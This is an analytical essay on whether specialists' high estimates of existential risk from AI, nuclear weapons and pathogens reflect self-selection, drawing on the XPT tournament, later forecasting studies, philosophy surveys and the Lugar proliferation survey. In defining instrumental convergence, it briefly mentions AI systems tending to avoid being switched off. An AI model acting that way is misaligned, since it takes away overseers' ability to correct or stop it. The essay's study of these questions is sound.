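Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of seeking this since at least October 2025, when *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the accusation. According to the Axios article *AI leaders beg*, Sacks repeated it after Amodei set out principles for legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

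Whether such rules would favour Anthropic depends on which companies have to follow them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, but 20% for one with $100 million. Rules that applied to both would therefore protect the larger company, while rules that applied only to the most advanced developers would leave the smaller one free to catch up. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, in an earlier exchange with Sacks, said Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage.

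The proposed wait is harder to classify. It would hold back the company with the strongest models, and in September Karpf had described Anthropic as winning the race. But if every leading company had to wait, Anthropic could also keep its lead. The wait would be more clearly against Anthropic's interests if it were longer for the leader than for the companies behind it, or if Anthropic accepted it before its competitors did. Amodei's essay lists voluntary steps the company has already taken, which are evidence of sincerity to the extent that the company lost time or sales by taking them.

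Karpf suggests a different test in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), observing that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. A delay would have been costly. But going ahead does not show that Amodei's worry is insincere, because someone who thinks a careful company should lead the race will also want that company to have money.

Amodei writes that he entered AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medicine and was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. A wish to protect the company can't have caused that early concern, though it could have influenced what he now proposes to do about the risks. He also argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. This may well be true, but it is also the belief that would best allow someone worried about AI to keep running an AI company.

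Sacks has interests of his own. Technology investors often gain from light regulation, so he would be speaking against those interests if he supported limits on the companies they invest in. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that in March he conceded that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a desire to shut out competitors, which weakens his own charge.

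## How far specialists and other forecasters differ

Researchers can look for bias in specialists' estimates by putting the same questions to skilled forecasters from outside their fields. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters.

### The tournament

The organisers wrote to institutes, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Analysts then chose the specialists from the applicants based on their publications and work history. Of the 80 specialists, 32 worked on AI, 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risk. Some were risk specialists only in a loose sense. In the previous year, 44% of the specialists had spent more than 200 hours working directly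 on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, and later in teams that combined the two groups. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining them. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as any fall in the population to below 5,000.

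It is hard to motivate people with a payment that depends on what happens by 2100. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained their solution in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). For short-range questions, they set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030. For long-range questions, they rewarded participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the specialists would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. In an earlier experiment on questions with known answers, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right, and both groups did better than people who received no reward. The organisers also gave cash prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. But they did not reward participants' own beliefs about each risk, which are the main results.

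### The medians

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians. The figures for AI come from a summary by Hadshar, those for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and those for pathogens from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. For these three risks, the specialist figures include only specialists in that risk. The last column shows the specialists' odds divided by the superforecasters'.

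| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 4 |
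| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Catastrophe from natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.8 |
| Extinction from natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 6 |

The figures for pathogens are the least reliable. The organisers feared that discussing deadly pathogens would spread dangerous information, so they asked about these outcomes only in surveys before and after the tournament. Fourteen biological specialists answered the first survey and seven answered the second, which supplied the medians in the table. If those seven disagreed as widely as the AI specialists did, chance could easily have moved their median by a factor of four. Even a shift of that size would leave a large gap between specialists and other forecasters on extinction from engineered pathogens.

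Participants stopped updating their tournament forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and answered the second survey in the months after the tournament. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the later summaries therefore record what people thought before the most rapid period of progress in AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the specialists' was about $65 million. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that GPT-4 had reportedly already cost $63 million. When the institute asked a few participants in May 2023 whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, most did not.

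The two groups differed less over how to allocate resources. When Hadshar compared how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as one caused by AI, but they may have thought that work on AI needed funding more.

### Where the gap is widest

Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Karger had wondered beforehand whether specialists would give higher numbers for everything, and this result counts against that. Astral Codex Ten points to similar agreement on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Participants mostly extrapolated in the same way when they had a past record to use.

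The gap also grows with the severity of the outcome. For every risk in the table, the ratio of the odds is larger for extinction, which nobody has experienced, than for catastrophe. The difference is clearest for nuclear weapons, where the specialists gave twice the superforecasters' odds of a catastrophe but seven times their odds of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. No one has been able to test models of nuclear winter against a real nuclear war.

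A selection effect would produce this pattern, because it distorts estimates most where informed people disagree most. But the same pattern would appear if specialists knew more. Anyone can look up how often large asteroids strike, so specialist knowledge gives little advantage there, but it could matter a great deal for engineered viruses. The superforecasters' methods could also explain the pattern. Many good forecasters start from how often something has happened, which tends to give a very low number for an event that has never happened.

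One large exception to the pattern is that the AI specialists and superforecasters differed by a larger ratio on the odds of extinction from AI for nearer dates, although we know more about the near future. The specialists' odds were 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. But the probabilities for 2030 were tiny, at 0.02% and 0.0001%, and few people can reliably tell one chance in 5,000 from one in a million. In percentage points, the gap grows with time, as we would expect.

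Nobody has measured how strongly belief in a risk affects who enters each field, so it is harder to check whether the gap is widest in the most self-selected fields. Governments and universities have employed nuclear strategists for decades, and many of them probably joined for reasons other than fear of extinction. Work on AI risk is newer and has recruited more through people who were already worried. The sixfold gap on AI catastrophe and the twofold gap on nuclear catastrophe are consistent with this difference, but the gaps on extinction are nearly equal. The organisers also recruited partly through organisations that study existential risk, so their nuclear and biological specialists may have been more worried than those fields as a whole. About 42% of all the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

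The nuclear forecasts allow a more direct test, because the Forecasting Research Institute separates nuclear specialists from other participants.

| Group | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Nuclear extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 8% | 0.55% |
| General existential-risk researchers | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Specialists in other risks | 8% | 0.19% |
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
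| College graduates | 10% | 2% |

If people chose to study whichever danger looked largest to them, nuclear specialists should have given much higher estimates of nuclear risk than specialists in other risks did. In the example where people chose among five equally large risks, the typical specialist rated their own risk about 28 times as likely as the others. The nuclear specialists gave the same median as other specialists for catastrophe and about three times the odds for extinction, so there may be some selection by subject, but much less than in the example. The general researchers, who had not chosen to focus on nuclear war, gave slightly higher odds of extinction than the nuclear specialists. Only 13 or 14 people answered in each of these two groups, so the difference means little, but it suggests that people can arrive at a high estimate without detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons.

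People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which a shared outlook could explain. They may be pessimists, or have good reasons to think that societies cope badly with any large shock. Karger thought the tournament could not distinguish these explanations. The risks may also be connected, since better AI could make it easier to design a pathogen.

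The biological forecasts are harder to explain by knowledge of particular dangers. Williams reports that the specialists expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory leaks by 2050 than the superforecasters did. They also expected no biological attack that killed more than 100,000 people, while the superforecasters thought one unlikely but possible. Yet the specialists thought extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was about 100 times as likely as the superforecasters did. They may have had in mind a route the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing the pathogen, or they may not have connected their extinction estimate with their more specific forecasts.

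The groups mostly agreed that AI would become very capable. The specialists' median date for an advanced system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The ratio of the specialists' odds to the superforecasters' fell only from nine to six, so most of the disagreement is about what happens once such systems exist.

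### Disagreement within each group

Estimates varied far more within each group than between the two groups' medians. The middle half of the AI specialists' estimates for extinction from AI ran from 0.25% to 12%, more than a fiftyfold range in the odds. At least a quarter of the specialists therefore gave a lower estimate than the median superforecaster. The superforecasters' highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one.

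If the two groups were the same size and superforecasters disagreed only as much as the AI specialists did, the eightfold gap between the medians would account for about 11% of the variation in everyone's log-odds. Superforecasters actually disagreed more, which lowers that share. A person's group is therefore a poor guide to their estimate, and someone who consults a single specialist may get a very high or very low number. The gap still matters to anyone who relies on a group's median, because taking the median does not remove a bias that the whole group shares.

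### Four months of argument

Before any discussion, the AI specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the ratio of the odds fell only from about 13 to 8. The superforecasters' median moved slightly away from the specialists' original estimate.

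Even this small convergence may have had little to do with persuasion. About half of the specialists dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried specialists were the most likely to leave, the group's median forecast would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger thought those who left would probably not have revised their forecasts much anyway, and told Rodriguez and Harris that news about AI during the tournament could also have had an effect.

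Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were Bayesians, because people who revise their probabilities in proportion to the evidence and share what they know should usually converge. They argue that it is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when they faced little risk of being embarrassed by events.

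Two other results fit this reading. The strongest proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions, but not on short-range questions whose answers would soon be known. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. On this account, people keep their short-range forecasts moderate because a mistake would be visible, while motivated reasoning can affect their forecasts for 2100 more strongly.

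However, a forecaster with no motive could show the same difference between long and short ranges. If one person expects some measure of AI's abilities to grow by 50% a year and another expects 60%, their forecasts will differ by 14% after two years and by a factor of 25 after fifty. Karger similarly said in the interview that it is hard to tell a flat line from an exponential curve near its start. He had also compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found little difference in their short-range forecasts. If researchers identify proponents by their long-range estimates, as he did there, those estimates will be extreme by definition.

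One possible reason proponents overestimated other people's forecasts is that their own friends and colleagues mostly worry about AI. Hadshar describes a possible example of the same effect among superforecasters, who predicted one another's answers better than specialists did but were no better at predicting the specialists' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts together, so they may have known what their friends thought.

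The paper's explanation should also apply to sceptics, who will face no more embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100 than proponents will. A superforecaster who dislikes alarming predictions could keep giving a low number without consequence. If so, the continued disagreement is evidence of stubbornness on both sides, not of which side has the better estimate.

The debate may also have been too shallow to persuade anyone. Karger recalled an exchange in which a specialist relied on Ord's estimates and a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, who complained that participants had to spread their attention over 59 questions. McCluskey met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small share of the participants, and found that many superforecasters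 thought recent progress in AI was hype. But shallow debate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in which worried and sceptical participants spent eight weeks on AI alone and still remained far apart.

### Newer comparisons

Later studies have found both a wider gap and almost no gap. For *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, which the study defined as more than 10 million deaths. The specialists' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, about a fivefold difference in the odds. In the 2022 tournament, the medians for a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 were 3.4% and 1.83%, about a twofold difference.

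These figures are also hard to reconcile. The tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity is about 800 million deaths, 80 times as many as the later study required. Yet superforecasters in the tournament gave the deadlier event a higher probability than superforecasters in the later study gave the less deadly one. Five extra years and a different set of people can hardly justify this. The inconsistency suggests that people respond to the word "catastrophe" more than to the number of deaths, and that the gap between two groups can depend heavily on how a study is set up.

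*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. According to a memo by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

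The near-agreement in this study could have several causes. The event was much smaller than extinction, and the questions about language models concerned 2028. Most of the specialists had doctorates and experience of laboratory biology, whereas eight of the tournament's 14 biological specialists were graduate students. Asking these 46 specialists the 2022 questions about extinction would show how much of the earlier gap came from the questions rather than the people.

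Generalist forecasters can also disagree with one another more than with specialists. In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of a similarly defined global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Their odds were more than four times those of the tournament's superforecasters, and higher than those of its specialists. Alexander suggests that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about existential risk.

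### Superforecasters as a comparison group

Superforecasters are identified by their accuracy on questions that usually resolve within two years, such as who will win an election. Tournaments commonly score such forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This hardly penalises mistakes about small risks. If an event has a true probability of 3%, someone who always says 0.38% scores only 0.0007 points worse per question on average than someone who says 3%. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% worsens the average score by 0.01 points, about 15 times as much. A tournament would need nearly 700 independent questions about 3% risks to show reliably that the difference between the first two forecasters was not due to luck.

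A forecaster could become a superforecaster while consistently underestimating rare events or overestimating them by a few percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall on 38 short-range questions about the tournament's subjects that resolved by mid-2025.

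Selection also affects who remains a superforecaster. Talented forecasters who become convinced that AI or a pandemic threatens humanity may leave to work on that danger, which would make those who remain less worried on average. This effect is probably modest. If superforecasters' log-odds followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and the most worried tenth left, the typical odds among the rest would fall by about a third, or by about 60% if the standard deviation were two units. Departures on this scale could explain part of an eightfold gap, but not most of it.

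Recruitment for the tournament may instead have made the measured gap between specialists and superforecasters too small. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the specialists were wrong about these risks. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also suspected that some of the most alarmed specialists had declined because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks.

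A commenter on the institute's announcement added that joining was a much stranger choice for a specialist than for a superforecaster, who already spends spare time on forecasting. The specialists who accepted may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity could soon die out. Their high dropout rate fits this suggestion, though those who left may just have been busy.

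Researchers who build AI without studying its dangers are also a self-selected comparison group. Belief in AI's power or enthusiasm for its benefits could have shifted their estimates in either direction. Their medians in the AI Impacts survey were higher than the tournament specialists' 3%, but that survey also counted some outcomes short of extinction.

Members of the public have not chosen a career based on their views on extinction, but their answers are unstable. The college graduates' median estimate for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers gave them a list of rare events and a new answer format. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. The institute had not repeated this test with specialists or superforecasters when Karger described it in 2024, so both groups' estimates may also depend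 partly on the format of the question.

In log-odds, the gap between two groups' medians is the error in one minus the error in the other. For extinction from AI, the specialists' median is about 0.9 units higher than the superforecasters'. If the superforecasters' median is correct, the specialists' is 0.9 units too high. If the superforecasters' median is 0.5 units too low, the specialists' is 0.4 units too high. If the superforecasters' median is 2 units too high, the specialists' is 2.9 units too high. The tournament measured a difference between two selected groups, and the true risk need not lie between their estimates.

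## Whether specialists arrived convinced or learned something

The tournament compared people who had already chosen their work, so its results can't show when the specialists' estimates became higher than the superforecasters'. Specialists may have been unusually worried before they entered their fields, or they may have started with ordinary views and grown more worried as they learned more.

Estimates collected before people chose their careers would show whether specialists arrived convinced or learned something. Future specialists would already give higher estimates than other people only if they arrived convinced. Researchers could also randomly assign some people to study the arguments, so that this group starts out no more worried on average than the rest.

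Both methods would measure whether study changes people's minds, but people can also learn mistakes from their teachers. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, recalls an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Most Oxford graduate students of Cohen's generation accepted a distinction between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is, while most Harvard students rejected it. Few can have chosen a university for its position on this question, so they probably learned their views there, and one group learned something false. Testing whether specialists have learned something true requires comparing their forecasts with events.

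### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion are the best-studied group of specialists whose beliefs differ sharply from those of their colleagues. In late 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 1,972 members of 99 leading philosophy departments for their views on 30 questions, and 931 responded. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) reports that 14.6% accepted or leaned towards theism. According to De Cruz, the figure was 72.3% among the 47 who listed philosophy of religion as a specialism and 11.6% among everyone else.

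These percentages imply that about 34 of the 136 theists in the survey, or one in four, specialised in philosophy of religion, compared with about 13 of the other 795 philosophers, or one in 60. In the model of entry, a correlation of 0.3 between belief and the inclination to enter a field was enough to raise specialists' typical odds tenfold when the career was rare. If selection alone produced the gap among philosophers, and belief in God varies along a bell curve, the correlation for philosophy of religion would be about 0.7.

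A second survey, in 2020, found a similar gap. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report that 78% of the specialists who took a side endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Specialists differed from other philosophers more on this subject than on any other. They suggest that there may be a case for giving specialists' opinions extra weight if the specialism shaped those opinions, but a weaker case if the opinions led people to the specialism. They add that their data do not show which happened.

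Among philosophers who answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, 10.1% favoured theism in 2009 and 10.7% in 2020. This group covered every specialism, so the result is only indirect evidence about philosophers of religion, but it suggests that established philosophers seldom change their minds about God. If study changes their views, it probably does so early.

De Cruz surveyed philosophers of religion, inviting them through a mailing list and two blogs, and analysed 139 replies. The respondents included 85 theists, 25 atheists and 8 agnostics, and most of the others had beliefs that did not fit these categories. Eleven of the theists had once been atheists or agnostics, and 12 of the atheists and agnostics had once been religious. Before these changes, the 118 respondents in the three groups would have included about 86 believers, compared with 85 at the time of the survey.

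If these 118 people had begun with the same share of theists as other philosophers in the 2009 survey, only about 14 would have been theists. A net 70 or so would then have had to come to believe in God later. The field's theist majority therefore seems to come almost entirely from people who already believed when they entered it.

De Cruz also reports that about a third of the atheists and agnostics were former believers, but only 13% of the theists were former atheists or agnostics. Far more people started as believers, so this difference doesn't show that studying the subject tends to weaken faith. Yet only about 14% of those who began with a religious belief lost it, while about 34% of those who began without one gained it. Neither figure shows which way the arguments move people, because those who lose their faith may also lose interest in the subject and leave.

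The survey has other weaknesses as a test of selection. Respondents described their past beliefs from memory, and those who lost their faith often did so as undergraduates, before they had specialised. De Cruz also had no comparison group of philosophers from other fields. If many of those philosophers grew up religious and lost their faith while studying philosophy, part of the gap comes from people who changed their minds and then specialised in other fields.

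The respondents' reasons for choosing the subject support the selection explanation. About 44% mentioned their religious upbringing or identity, 33% a philosophical interest in the questions, and 20% their education. Only 7%, all of them Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their beliefs. Wanting to understand one's own faith is a respectable reason to study it, but it skews the field's membership as much as wanting to win converts does.

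Many respondents reported smaller changes. About 16% had become less dogmatic, 17% thought their beliefs had become better grounded or more sophisticated, and 18% had changed little or not at all. De Cruz concludes that prejudice is less of a problem in the field than people commonly think. However, motivated reasoning could also leave a believer with the same conclusion and better arguments for it. For 14% of respondents, religion took priority over philosophy. One of them would "redo my sums" if philosophy contradicted the plain reading of Scripture. De Cruz also cites earlier studies in which theists were more impressed by arguments for God's existence and atheists by arguments against it. *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion*, by two philosophers in the field, describes it as too partisan and too polemical.

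Risk specialists probably differ from their colleagues for somewhat different reasons than philosophers of religion do. Many philosophers of religion grew up in a faith, which gave them a reason to care about the subject before they met the arguments. Hardly anyone grows up in a family that fears engineered pandemics, so early belief is probably less correlated with entering the field of risk research. But the example of philosophy of religion shows that a large majority of specialists can accept a claim that most of their colleagues reject, with little evidence that studying the subject persuaded them.

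### Familiarity with AI safety

Nobody has a comparable record of what AI safety researchers believed before they entered the field. The nearest evidence is Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, in which the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the people who stated their occupation, which fits eight people out of 86. Most of them came from a Cambridge research fellowship that funded the survey and that Field also held. Field accepts that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

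Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Another was scalable oversight, ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

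Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The eight safety researchers alone could have produced most of this correlation. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they also scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than everyone else on familiarity, they would create a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the rest.

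Each group knew more about the subject it worked on. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with concepts from ordinary machine learning, so it would be wrong to conclude that the unconcerned respondents knew less about AI in general.

Field suggests that people may doubt the risks more because they don't know the research than because they disagree with it. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers are concerned about AI, and that 50 of the 100 take a course on AI safety for reasons unrelated to their views. If the course raises the concerned share of those who take it from 40% to 60%, 30 of them will be concerned, compared with 20 of the 50 who did not take it. But selection would produce the same correlation between knowing the research and being concerned if researchers who were already concerned were more likely to take the course.

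Now suppose that nobody changes their mind. Fifty of the 100 researchers are concerned from the start, and 30 of them choose to take the course, along with 20 of the 50 who are unconcerned. A survey would again show that 30 of the 50 who took the course are concerned, compared with 20 of the 50 who didn't. The two cases would give different results only if all 100 had to take the course. Then 60 would end up concerned in the first case and 50 in the second.

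Field's survey included a small experiment. Software assigned each participant at random to read one of four passages. Three were warnings, including a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading.

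After reading, participants were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance. They responded to the warnings much as they did to the WIRED article. They found Russell's passage the most convincing, although it did not measurably change their views.

This counts a little against the idea that sceptics would become worried if someone showed them the arguments. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If people's answers before and after had a correlation of about 0.8, a comparison between groups of that size could reliably detect only a shift of about 0.6 points or more. To produce a shift that large, a five-minute passage would have had to close more than a third of the gap between academics and safety researchers. Specialists study for years, so an experiment that lasted a term would be a much better test of the effects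 of study. The short reading may not fully explain the result, though, since worried and sceptical forecasters in the later collaboration on AI risk also failed to converge after eight weeks of argument.

### Forecasts with known answers

Scoring forecasts avoids the question of how specialists came to their views. If they know more than others, they should predict events better, whether they were worried before they began studying the risks or became worried later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports in detail that specialists and superforecasters nearly tied on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

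The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Specialists and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, so specialists had little chance to show what they knew in the overall scores.

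The questions about AI separated the groups more clearly. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what AI systems actually achieved.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
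| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the specialists did so by less. The last column gives likelihood ratios in favour of the specialists' expectations. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and together the results would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models led to all four results. If they amount to one event, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. The true strength of the evidence is somewhere between these figures.

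This evidence supports the specialists on how fast AI would improve. It bears less on how dangerous AI will be, because the two groups' estimates of extinction risk stayed far apart even when both groups were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour had arrived.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the specialists by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the specialists. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million. People may join a technical field partly because they expect it to advance quickly. That expectation would make their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast but too optimistic when it is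 slow, so the specialists' success on AI may owe something to a general habit of expecting progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave different estimates of long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so this record doesn't show that either the worried or the unworried participants were better forecasters. But only four of the 38 questions measured these advances in AI, and someone could do well overall while badly misjudging them. Checking whether the participants who foresaw AI's progress gave higher estimates of its long-range risk would be more useful, although even that comparison would be rough with so few questions.

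The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a yes would again favour the specialists' view of AI's progress.

The 22 participants in the later collaboration on AI risk looked for questions that would bear more directly on the danger. Hadshar reports that they searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates most. The participants included a worried group, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, who put it at 0.12%. The worried group's odds were about 200 times the sceptics', so an event could raise a sceptic's estimate to 20% only if it were about 200 times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't.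 Few things that could happen by 2030 meet that standard.

### Ten years after the Lugar survey

Some older forecasts by risk specialists can now be checked against events. In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 completed it. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) gives their estimates for four kinds of attack anywhere in the world.

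| Attack | Median, within 5 years | Median, within 10 years | Mean, within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists, with numerous deaths | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists, with numerous deaths | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |

By 2015 there had been no nuclear attack, no dirty bomb on this scale and no major biological attack by terrorists. It is harder to say whether there had been a major chemical attack by terrorists. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs containing chlorine in 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths. A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, but Western governments blamed the Syrian government, and the question was about terrorists.

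Five years without a nuclear attack would not show that the experts were alarmists, because an attack with a 10% chance of happening will fail to happen nine times out of ten. At the end of 2009, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) noted that the world had avoided the worst cases so far and suggested that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the experts' five-year estimates to be valid, but most of their individual estimates implied a quiet year.

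A single non-event is weak evidence even against a forecast of 30%. Someone who gave a 30% chance of an attack gave a 70% chance of no attack, while a rival who gave 3% gave a 97% chance of none. The likelihood ratio in the rival's favour is 0.97/0.70, or about 1.4. An outsider who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the rival a 58% chance of being right. It would take ten independent non-events of this kind to favour the rival by 20 to 1.

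Four non-events together are somewhat stronger evidence. Lugar warned that the risks were not independent, but thought the answers implied a combined chance of up to 70% that at least one attack would occur within ten years. At 70%, the chance of no attack was 30%. A sceptic who had put the combined risk at 10% would have given it a 90% chance, so the absence of attacks favours the sceptic's estimate by three to one. Four experts had been certain that a nuclear attack would happen within ten years, and they were wrong.

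The same experts did much worse on a question that people seldom mention, in which Lugar asked how many countries without a working nuclear weapon would acquire one. For the next ten years, both the mean and the median answer were four, and 69 of the 77 experts who answered expected at least two. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and no other country had joined it by 2015. For 20 years, the median answer was six, and all but three of the 63 who answered expected at least two, but the total was still no more than one by 2025.

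This result is more informative than the absence of attacks because the experts had predicted that new nuclear states would probably emerge. If the expected number over ten years is four, and each country decides independently, the chance of seeing at most one is about 9%. If the expected number is one, the chance is about 74%, so the outcome favours the lower forecast by about eight to one. But countries respond to one another's weapons programmes, which makes both very high and very low totals more likely and weakens the evidence somewhat. Even so, nearly all the experts who answered were wrong in the same direction.

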